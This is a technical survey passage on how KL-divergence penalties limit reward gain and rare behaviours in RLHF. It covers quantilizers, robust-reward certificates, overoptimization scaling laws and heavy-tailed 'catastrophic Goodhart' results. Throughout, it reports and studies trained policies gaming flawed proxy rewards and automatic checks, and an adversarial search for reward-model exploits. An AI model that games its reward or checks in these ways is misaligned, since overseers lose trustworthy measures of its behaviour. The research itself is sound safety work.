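A bound on KL divergence limits the ratio of the policy π's probabilities to the reference model's for all but a limited part of π's probability. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Block and Polyanskiy that bounds the excess, which is the total probability that π gives to responses beyond M times their reference probability. For an f-divergence of size D, the excess is at most M · D/f(M). For a KL divergence of ρ, this limit simplifies to ρ/log M, so at 1 nat and M = 1,000 the excess can be up to 14%. For a chi-squared divergence of 1 and the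 same M, the limit is 0.1%.

### How far the mean reward can move

Developers usually follow the mean reward during training, and a KL budget limits that as well. The dual formula from DRO, with reward in place of loss, gives

E_π[r] ≤ λρ + λ log E_π0[exp(r/λ)] for every λ > 0.

Let μ be the mean reward under the reference policy. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E_π0[exp(t(r − μ))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting t = 1/λ turns the bound into

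E_π[r] − μ ≤ λρ + σ²/(2λ).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = σ/√(2ρ), where it equals σ√(2ρ). Mroueh proves this square-root law. Applying the same argument to −r shows that the mean also cannot fall by more than σ√(2ρ).

The largest possible gain is 0.45σ at 0.1 nats, 1.41σ at 1 nat and 4.47σ at 10 nats, so doubling it takes four times the divergence. If the reward is exactly normal under the reference policy, πopt attains this maximum. It raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, and setting ρ to that divergence in σ√(2ρ) also gives σ²/β. No training algorithm can achieve a larger gain with the same reference policy and divergence limit. Mroueh notes that earlier experiments had found the proxy reward rising with the square root of KL, for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

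Best-of-n comes close to the limit for normally distributed rewards. With 1,000 samples, the mean gain is 3.24σ and the ceiling is 3.44σ. Returns diminish sooner when measured by win rate, another common measure, which is how often a best-of-n response beats an ordinary reference response. Beirami and colleagues show that this rate is at most n/(n + 1). For n = 16, that bound is already 94%, and the divergence is at most 1.84 nats.

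The sub-Gaussian condition is the assumption most likely to fail. It holds for any bounded reward, but Mroueh notes that reward models typically end in a linear layer, whose output has no fixed range. If the reward's tails are slightly heavier than sub-Gaussian (Mroueh uses the sub-gamma class), the bound gains a term proportional to ρ itself, and if they are much heavier, a small KL divergence does not limit the mean reward at all.

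The law applies to any score, including the true reward, provided σ describes that score under the reference policy. If the score is 1 when a behavior occurs and 0 otherwise, σ = 1/2 always works, and the law reduces to Pinsker's inequality. The two-outcome calculation is therefore better for rare behaviors, while the square-root law is better for scores that vary across most responses.

### Quantilizers

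Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which enforces a ratio bound directly. It ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and draws at random from the top share, for example the top 10%. Every response in that share becomes 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the others get zero probability. In general, keeping the top 1/M gives a ratio bound of M, a KL divergence of log M and a chi-squared divergence of M − 1. The CVaR adversary does the same reweighting but puts the maximum weight on the worst responses.

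The guarantee concerns costs that the proxy reward leaves out. Suppose each response has an unknown, nonnegative cost. No response is more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the expected cost is at most M times as high. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% and has an expected cost at most 100 times that of the reference policy.

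Conversely, if a policy makes even one response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does, a cost that falls only on that response breaks the guarantee. A developer who knows only the cost's average under the reference policy therefore needs a ratio bound. Among policies that satisfy this bound, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward.

That safety comes with somewhat lower reward. The table compares quantilizers with the best policy at the same KL divergence, for a reward that is normally distributed under the reference policy. The last two columns again use a one-in-a-million behavior.

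| Share kept | KL | Gain, quantilizer | Gain, KL-optimal policy | Limit from ratio bound | Limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 1.75σ | 2.15σ | 0.001% | 20% |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 2.67σ | 3.03σ | 0.01% | 38% |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.37σ | 3.72σ | 0.1% | 55% |

The quantilizer loses between 9% and 18% of the gain, but the limit on the rare behavior falls by a factor of at least 500. On these numbers, the ratio bound looks like it sacrifices little reward for a much tighter limit, though real rewards may not be normally distributed.

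Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one, a one-legged hopper earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while the true reward counted distance traveled and time upright. In another, a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalized. Carey compared networks trained to imitate only the top-scoring human demonstrations with networks trained to imitate all the demonstrations and networks trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

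Reinforcement learning scored high on the proxy but low on the true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers always beat it on the true reward. The quantilizers rarely beat plain imitation, though. The one that kept the top 1% did much better than imitation on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied in theory only in pinball, and the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, so the ratio bound was not exact.

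The guarantee fails if the missing part of the reward can be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. Large hidden benefits and harms may cancel out under the reference policy, and selecting by proxy reward may keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation has a guarantee.

A developer can build a quantilizer from a language model by sampling many responses and drawing from the best of them, but this requires generating many responses for each one used. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and an author at the research organization Forethought calls it an open problem.

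### From tokens to whole responses

MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because ratio bounds multiply. If two separate choices each have a ratio bound of 8, a particular pair of choices can become 64 times as likely. A language model generates text one token at a time, so a cap of 1.01 on each token's probability ratio allows a ratio of about 21,000 for a response of 1,000 tokens.

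KL divergences add instead of multiplying. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write out the chain rule for a method that steers a frozen model by adding vectors to its internal states:

KL(π||π0) = sum over positions t of the mean KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at t.

The mean at each position is over the text that the trained policy has generated so far. Measuring token divergences on responses from the reference policy or a fixed dataset gives a different quantity, which can't be used in the bounds above. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) makes the same point about training objectives, where the direction of the KL determines which model must generate the text.

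Moving a token's probability from 50% to 57% takes about 0.01 nats of divergence, and a shift that small is hard to notice. Shifts of this size at each of 1,000 tokens use up a 10-nat budget.

| Mean KL per token | Total for 1,000 tokens | Limit for a one-in-a-million behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 10 nats | 76% |
| 0.014 | 14 nats | no limit |

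Keeping the behavior below 1% would require a total of 0.08 nats, or 0.00008 per token.

Many training objectives now average over tokens. *SmartThinker* (2026) gives one such version of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, that divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the same token count. This leaves their relative weight unchanged, but it makes per-token KL the natural figure to report. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a token average and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, so a mean of 0.01 nats per token could mean a total of about 10 nats per response.

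Nothing forces the policy to spread its divergence evenly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math problems. In one model more than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence, and in another more than 98%. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end. The team then mixed the two models' tokens. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered its gains in accuracy, and a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction removed them. (The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2 at any position, so these results do not convert into a KL total.)

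Harmful behavior can also depend on a few tokens, such as when the first words of an answer settle whether the model refuses. If all the divergence falls on one such token, a mean of 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens is enough to raise the probability of complying from one in a million to 9.5%.

Developers can only estimate the total divergence. An exact calculation would sum over every possible response, which *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes as far from straightforward for neural models, so developers average the log-ratio over sampled responses. Suppose training has raised a one-in-a-million behavior to 1% and changed nothing else. The true divergence is 0.08 nats, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of responses that show the behavior. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of them, which would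 make the estimate about zero.

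## The KL penalty as a hedge against a wrong reward

A limit on KL caps how far the mean true reward can fall, but using the cap requires knowing how the true reward varies under the reference policy. The KL penalty also guarantees that, if the proxy's errors meet a certain condition under the reference policy, the trained policy's mean true reward is at least the value of the penalized objective, which training already estimates. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this for KL and a wider family of divergences.

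### From a penalty to a set of rewards

Fix one prompt, and let r′ be a candidate for the true reward. Write δ = r − r′ for the proxy's overestimate of each response, which is negative where the proxy is too low. The mean true reward is E_π[r] − E_π[δ], so a floor under it requires a ceiling on the mean overestimate. The dual formula from DRO provides one, with δ in place of the loss and the trained policy in place of the shifted distribution:

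E_π[δ] ≤ β · KL(π||π0) + β log E_π0[exp(δ/β)].

This inequality is one half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Substituting it gives

E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π||π0) − β log E_π0[exp(δ/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the penalized objective. The third is a correction that depends on the proxy's errors under the reference policy, not on the trained policy. If E_π0[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1, the correction does not reduce the bound, so the penalized objective is a lower bound on the mean true reward. This lower bound is called the certificate, and the rewards r′ that satisfy the condition form the robust set.

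A reward in the robust set attains the floor exactly. If δ = β log(π/π0), then E_π0[exp(δ/β)] is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, so the reward lowered by δ is in the set. The mean of δ under π is β · KL(π||π0), so the mean of the lowered reward equals the penalized objective. Maximizing "expected reward minus β KL" is therefore the same problem as maximizing the worst expected reward over the robust set.

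For the Background's three-response example with β = 1, the worst-case reward is easy to compute.

| Response | π0 | πopt | Proxy reward | Worst-case overestimate | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.079 | 1.386 | 0.693 |

The adversary lowers the reward of C, which training made four times as likely, by 1.386, and has to raise A's reward to stay within the set. All three responses then have the same reward, 0.693, so no change of policy would increase the expected reward against this adversary. That value is also β log Z, the best attainable objective, so every other policy has a lower certificate.

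### Which errors the set contains

Each response adds a positive amount, π0(y) · exp(δ(y)/β), to an expectation that must not exceed 1, so the proxy can overestimate any one response by at most β log(1/π0(y)). With β = 0.1, this limit is 1.38 reward units for a response with a reference probability of one in a million and 0.23 for one with a reference probability of 10%. The same limit applies to a class of responses that the proxy overrates equally, such as all answers with a flattering tone, if we replace π0(y) with the total reference probability of the class.

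A reward can reach this limit only if the proxy is far too low for all other responses. If the proxy is exact for those responses, they contribute almost 1 to the expectation, and the condition permits no overestimate. The correction term is more informative here than the yes-or-no condition, and the table shows it for a class with a reference probability of one in a million, at β = 0.1, with no other errors.

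| Overestimate | Correction to the certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 1.38 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 0.62 |
| 3.0 | 1.62 |

The overestimate barely lowers the floor until it exceeds the limit of 1.38, after which each additional unit lowers the floor by almost a full unit.

In the Background's case where C's true reward is −1, the expectation is 3.07, so the case lies outside the set. The correction of 1.12 lowers the floor from 0.69 to −0.43. The actual mean true reward is −0.19, which is above the lowered floor.

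A larger β allows larger errors in the reward but lowers the certificate. In the toy example, increasing β from 0.5 to 2 raises the limit on C's overestimate from 1.15 to 4.61 and lowers the certificate at the optimum from 1.05 to 0.54.

### How the result developed

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found the game for a single decision. Their adversary subtracts an amount from each option's payoff and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. They proved that the adversary's best strategy leaves the agent indifferent among its options, as in the last column of the toy example, and concluded that acting randomly protects an agent from adversarial reductions in its payoffs.

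Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the result to tasks with many steps. They allow any concave objective over the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. They show that the optimal policy with the penalty is also optimal without it if the worst-case reward replaces the original one.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) describes an explicit set of rewards that a related method hedges against. This method rewards the policy for being random and has no reference policy. The paper also covers changes in the environment. A simulated robot trained this way pushed a puck to its goal by many routes, so some routes still worked after the experimenters added an obstacle. The theorem about environment changes requires training on a modified, more pessimistic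 reward. It matters little for ordinary text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*).

Without a reference policy, the condition on errors is that the unweighted sum of exp(δ/β) over all actions is at most 1. A perfectly accurate reward has δ = 0 everywhere, so its sum equals the number of actions and it fails this condition. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute two odd conclusions in the earlier work to this problem, that such policies are not robust even for their own training reward and that stronger regularization can make them less robust. Weighting the sum by a normalized reference policy removes both conclusions.

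*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against the worst of them. For example, if the reward errors in each state lie in a Euclidean ball of radius α, the penalty is α times the Euclidean norm of the policy's action probabilities. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an explicit search for the worst case. If the environment's dynamics can change too, the penalty must also depend on the estimated value of future states.

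Derman and colleagues derive the KL penalty from a set that limits each response's overestimate separately to log(π/π0), or to β log(π/π0) for a penalty of strength β. In the toy example, A's overestimate must then be −0.693 or lower, so the set excludes an exactly correct proxy. Brekelmans and colleagues limit only the weighted average of the overestimates, which gives a larger set with the same worst case. They also give the worst-case reward for any policy, optimal or not.

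Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, applied the theorem to language-model responses. Their method replaces the best-of-n choice with a random draw from the KL-penalized optimum. They state that it optimizes worst-case performance, assuming the reward model's error lies in the robust set. Their experiments tested whether regularized sampling gives better responses, which it could do even if that assumption is false.

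### Other divergences

The derivation extends to any f-divergence. Let u = π/π0, and let f* be the function from the DRO dual, so that us ≤ f(u) + f*(s) for every number s. Setting s = (δ − η)/β and averaging under π0 gives, for any constant η,

E_π[δ] ≤ β · D(π||π0) + η + β · E_π0[f*((δ − η)/β)].

The robust set consists of the rewards for which some η makes the last two terms sum to at most zero. For KL, the best η gives the exponential condition again. For chi-squared, a sufficient condition without an exponential is that the mean of δ under π0, plus its variance divided by 4β, is at most zero.

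If the policy gives every response nonzero probability, the worst-case overestimate is β · f′(π/π0) plus a constant. Brekelmans and colleagues work this out for α-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL and half the chi-squared divergence. If the penalty on large ratios is strong enough to affect the policy's shape, but the optimal policy still gives some responses zero probability, the adversary no longer makes all responses equally good.

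In the Background's other example, training raises a rare response from 0.001 to 0.1. In the worst case, the reward overestimates that response by 4.6β under KL and by 188β under chi-squared. Chi-squared therefore hedges against a much larger error on the response that training favored most, but it subtracts 9.81β from the certificate, compared with 0.37β for KL.

### An adversary constrained by preference data

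The adversary behind the KL penalty ignores how much evidence the developer has about each response. Its limits depend on π0 alone, so a response that appears in thousands of human comparisons and one that appears in none get the same treatment if they have the same reference probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use an adversary that has to fit the comparisons. For each policy, it picks the reward model r that minimizes

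η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π||π0)) + L(r).

L(r) is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data, and η is now a positive weight. The adversary can lower the reward of responses that the data provide little information about without raising L(r) much, but contradicting recorded choices raises it. The formula subtracts the mean reward of a baseline policy because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. The developer wants the policy for which this minimum is highest.

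Solving that problem directly would be difficult for a language model. Under regularity conditions on the class of reward models, however, Liu and colleagues prove that the adversary can move first without changing the solution. The best reply to a given reward is then the familiar πopt, which means that r = β log(πopt/π0) + β log Z. Substituting this cancels log Z and leaves a loss to minimize over policies:

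DPO loss + ηβ · (mean of −log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses).

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. In the experiments, the baseline responses are the ones in the dataset that people or AI judges preferred.

DPO needs another term even though its derivation already includes a KL penalty, because it learns the reward and the policy together. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) explains that every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π0) plus a constant for each prompt. Under that reward, the penalized objective equals the constant, which comparisons cannot determine, so the certificate for a DPO policy under its own implicit reward is an arbitrary number.

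Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses, a, b and c, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. Any policy that sometimes answers a and never answers b minimizes the DPO loss, even if it answers c half the time and c is the worst response. The supervised term breaks the tie between these policies by moving all the probability to a.

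Their theorem bounds how far the learned policy's true reward can fall short of any chosen comparison policy's. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of human comparisons. The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of reward models and lies between 0 and a maximum R, and that the data cover the comparison policy. Coverage means that a reward model that is accurate on the dataset cannot be arbitrarily wrong about that policy's responses. These conditions replace membership in the robust set, and the data need not cover every bad response.

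The constants are too large for the bound to certify a particular model. One factor is (1 + e^R)², about 22,000 for R = 5. Even with favorable values for everything else, the bound stays above 5, the largest possible shortfall, until N exceeds seven million, whereas one of the two training datasets had about 60,000 prompts.

The measured gains were small. The experiments started from two models of about seven billion parameters and compared DPO with and without the supervised term on 150 held-out prompts per model. GPT-4 preferred the version with the term 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, with a standard error of about four points. On AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. The term also kept the probability of preferred responses from falling as it does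 under DPO alone, but this is weak evidence that it reduced the damage from reward errors, because the term directly trains the model to keep that probability high.

### How much the certificate is worth

A policy can satisfy the certificate and still be worse than the reference policy. If E_π0[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1, then by Jensen's inequality the mean of δ under π0 is at most zero, so the reference policy's mean true reward is at least its mean proxy reward and may be much higher. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C in the toy example are 2, 0.693 and 0.693. This reward is in the set because E_π0[exp(δ/β)] is 0.78. Training lowers the mean true reward from 1.48 to 1.09, which still satisfies the certificate of 0.69.

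Subtracting the reference policy's true mean from both sides of the inequality gives a more useful comparison:

gain in true reward ≥ gain in the penalized objective − β log E_π0[exp((δ − E_π0[δ])/β)].

Constant errors now cancel, which is appropriate because preference data cannot reveal them. If the proxy reward and its error are both normally distributed under π0, with standard deviations σ and σe, the right-hand side at the optimum is (σ² − σe²)/(2β). Training is then guaranteed to help if the proxy's errors vary less across reference responses than the proxy reward does. This requirement is fairly mild, but the guaranteed improvement also keeps growing as β shrinks, which depends on the normal distribution being accurate far into the tails.

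The certificate is also limited to the prompts on which training raised the objective. The inequality holds for any prompt, using that prompt's own KL divergence and errors, but the floor on a new prompt can be very low. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 50 nats on such a prompt subtracts 5 reward units. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's new probability to its training probability. This ratio is infinite if the new prompts include a kind that training excluded. To support their assumption that the ratio is bounded, they plotted prompt embeddings, reduced from 1,536 dimensions to two, and the benchmark prompts overlapped with the training prompts, but such plots cannot show that the assumption holds.

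Most importantly, nobody observes whether the true reward is in the set. A developer can estimate the penalized objective from samples, but estimating the correction requires true rewards for responses from the reference policy. It can also be dominated by rare, large overestimates. In the earlier table, an overestimate of 2 on a one-in-a-million class produces a correction of 0.62, but 10,000 labelled reference responses would probably include none from that class. When errors are heavy-tailed, the expectation in the correction can be infinite, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how KL regularization can then fail.

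The reward model does not fill this gap because an ordinary one outputs a single score with no measure of its uncertainty, as Hahami and colleagues note. They also separate two choices that the KL penalty combines: how strongly to penalize moving away from the reference policy, and how cautious to be about the reward. One β sets both, although a developer might have good reasons to let the policy move far while distrusting particular scores. Developers can instead build the caution into the reward model, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on such a model no longer needed the KL penalty.

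## Large reward errors and the limits of the KL penalty

Computing the correction to the KL certificate requires true rewards, which developers rarely have. Experimenters avoid this problem by replacing the human judges with a large reward model. Because the large model can score any response, they can track the scores it gives a policy while the policy trains on a smaller reward model that imitates the large one.

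### Overoptimization in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), at first without a KL penalty. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell.

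Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n,
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. Making the policy five times larger hardly changed the KL at which the gold reward peaked.

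Gao and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with KL penalties of several strengths. At any given KL, a penalized run had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalized one but the same gold reward. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, because it changed how far the policy moved along the curve of gold reward against KL but didn't change the curve itself. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

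Newer models show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model against a proxy reward without a KL penalty. The proxy agreed with a held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The held-out reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats under PPO and 39 nats under GRPO.

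Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons. No policy within K nats of the reference policy can then gain more than

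σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in this formula gives the familiar square-root law. The other term limits how much divergence the data can support. With p = 1, an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, and the largest possible gain by only 37%. Over the same range of M, the peak gold reward in their experiments grew roughly in proportion to √log M, after an initial offset. (For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well.) A developer who relies on this result would choose the KL budget according to the size of the dataset, and would find that even a very large dataset justifies only a modest budget.

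Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge, scoring responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its scores, and then trained three language models against these judges. Most of the resulting policies eventually received the full 9 from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the gold judge dropped. Larger judges only delayed the drop, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

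A strong enough penalty keeps a policy from moving that far, but it also has drawbacks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising β kept a summarization model at lower KL, but a method that suppressed only the updates for which the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward than any β in the comparison. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the reward came from an automatic check that accepted correct answers but also some exploits. In one setting, ordinary training made the exploits rarer, but raising β to 0.3 returned the mix of correct answers and exploits to that of the base model, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

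### Unbounded reward at vanishing divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* which reward errors a KL limit can control even in principle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, meaning that exp(st) · P(X > t) grows without limit for every s > 0.

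Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a number M and however small a number ε we choose, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability above it to c/t, multiplying every probability above t by one factor and every probability below t by another. The added probability of about c/t falls on values larger than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

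(c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose a reward X has P(X > t) = 1/t² for t of 1 or more. The probability of exceeding 10,000 is then one in 100 million. Raising it to 0.1% multiplies it by 100,000, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.001 × log(100,000) − 0.001 = 0.0105 nats. Values above 10,000 average 20,000 under this tail, so the mean rises by about 20. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, the square-root law requires 200 nats for the same gain.

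The next table repeats the calculation for higher thresholds. The second column shows the result of moving a probability of 10/t above the threshold, which always raises the mean by about 20. The last two columns show the results of moving a probability of 1/√t instead.

| Threshold t | KL, moving 10/t | Rise in mean, moving 1/√t | KL, moving 1/√t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 200 | 0.13 |
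| 1 million | 0.00015 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.000002 | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

In the last two columns, the mean grows without limit while the KL shrinks toward zero. (The chi-squared divergence for the second column stays at about 100, so a tight chi-squared limit would rule those changes out.)

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* shows that the same failure occurs with Weibull tails, which are thinner than 1/t² and have P(X > t) = exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. For θ = 1/2, the probability of exceeding 10,000 is e^−100, and raising it to 0.1% takes a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats. For an exponential tail, where θ = 1, raising the probability of exceeding 10,000 to 0.1% takes 10 nats.

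Theorem 2 covers light tails, which shrink at least exponentially. For these, a bound on the KL also bounds the mean, which returns to its original value as the KL goes to zero. The dual formula from DRO explains this because its expectation, E_π0[exp(X/λ)], is finite for some λ if the tail is light and infinite for every λ if it is heavy.

Theorem 3 applies the construction to language models. It assumes that adding a given token to a text always gives the same result and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which hold for ordinary text generation. If the reward under π0 is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε. This policy multiplies π0's probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. A policy whose next-token probabilities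 can be set freely after every prefix can produce any distribution over complete responses, including this one.

Suppose the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed. By Theorem 2, a policy with almost zero KL has almost the same mean true reward as the reference policy, yet its mean proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The term overstates the harm, since training fails to improve the mean true reward but barely lowers it. In the worked example, 99.9% of the responses still come from almost exactly the reference distribution. The mean true reward could fall far at such a small KL only if V itself had a heavy tail on the negative side.

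### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses generated by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated responses looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. The generated responses are the more relevant test, because the reference policy in RLHF is a language model and almost never produces sequences of random tokens.

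They also searched for extreme rewards directly, using an algorithm developed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. It changed tokens over 1,000 iterations to maximize Starling's score. The highest-scoring sequence it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would gain only 0.026 in mean reward, far less than selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would gain at the same KL.

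These results make heavy tails look unlikely in the two models, but they cannot rule them out. The event in the worked example has a probability of one in 100 million, so 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss it, and no feasible sample would include the e^−100 event. The adversarial search maximized reward regardless of probability, but a low-KL exploit has to be reasonably probable as well as highly rewarded. The results also measure the proxy reward, not its error. The proxy reward could in theory be light-tailed even if its error were heavy-tailed, because the true reward could cancel the error out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. The tail-aware paper also reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so one of its experiments made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. In another, adversarial token sequences produced heavy tails by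 exploiting weaknesses in the reward model itself.

### Light tails and dependent errors

Theorem 4 gives the favorable case. Suppose V and X are both light-tailed and independent of each other under the reference policy, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Then the mean true reward under πopt grows without limit as β goes to zero. (The theorem takes for granted that πopt exists for every β, which requires tails that shrink faster than exponentially.)

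Independence matters because πopt multiplies probabilities by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under π0, this reweighting acts on each separately, so V has the same distribution as if the designers had optimized the true reward directly at the same β. The error only adds divergence that does not increase V. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that optimizes U gains 3.16 in true reward at 10 nats of divergence, compared with 4.47 for a policy that optimizes V alone.

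Weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error averages zero at every level of V, so the proxy is unbiased. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the optimization gets stronger, the mean true reward approaches 1 and never goes beyond it. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because mediocre responses with V close to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.)

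Dependent errors can also make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except on a class of responses with a total reference probability of one in a million. The proxy gives these responses a reward of 8, but their true reward is −1. The rewards of all other responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| β | KL | Share of responses in the bad class | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
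|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.2% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 1.75 | 6.3% | 1.95 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 7.76 | 55% | 5.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 13.2 | 96% | 7.75 | −0.84 |

In this example, the error never exceeds 9 and every distribution has a light tail, so Theorems 1 and 3 do not apply. The true reward still peaks and then falls, as in the experiments, at KL values that real training reaches.

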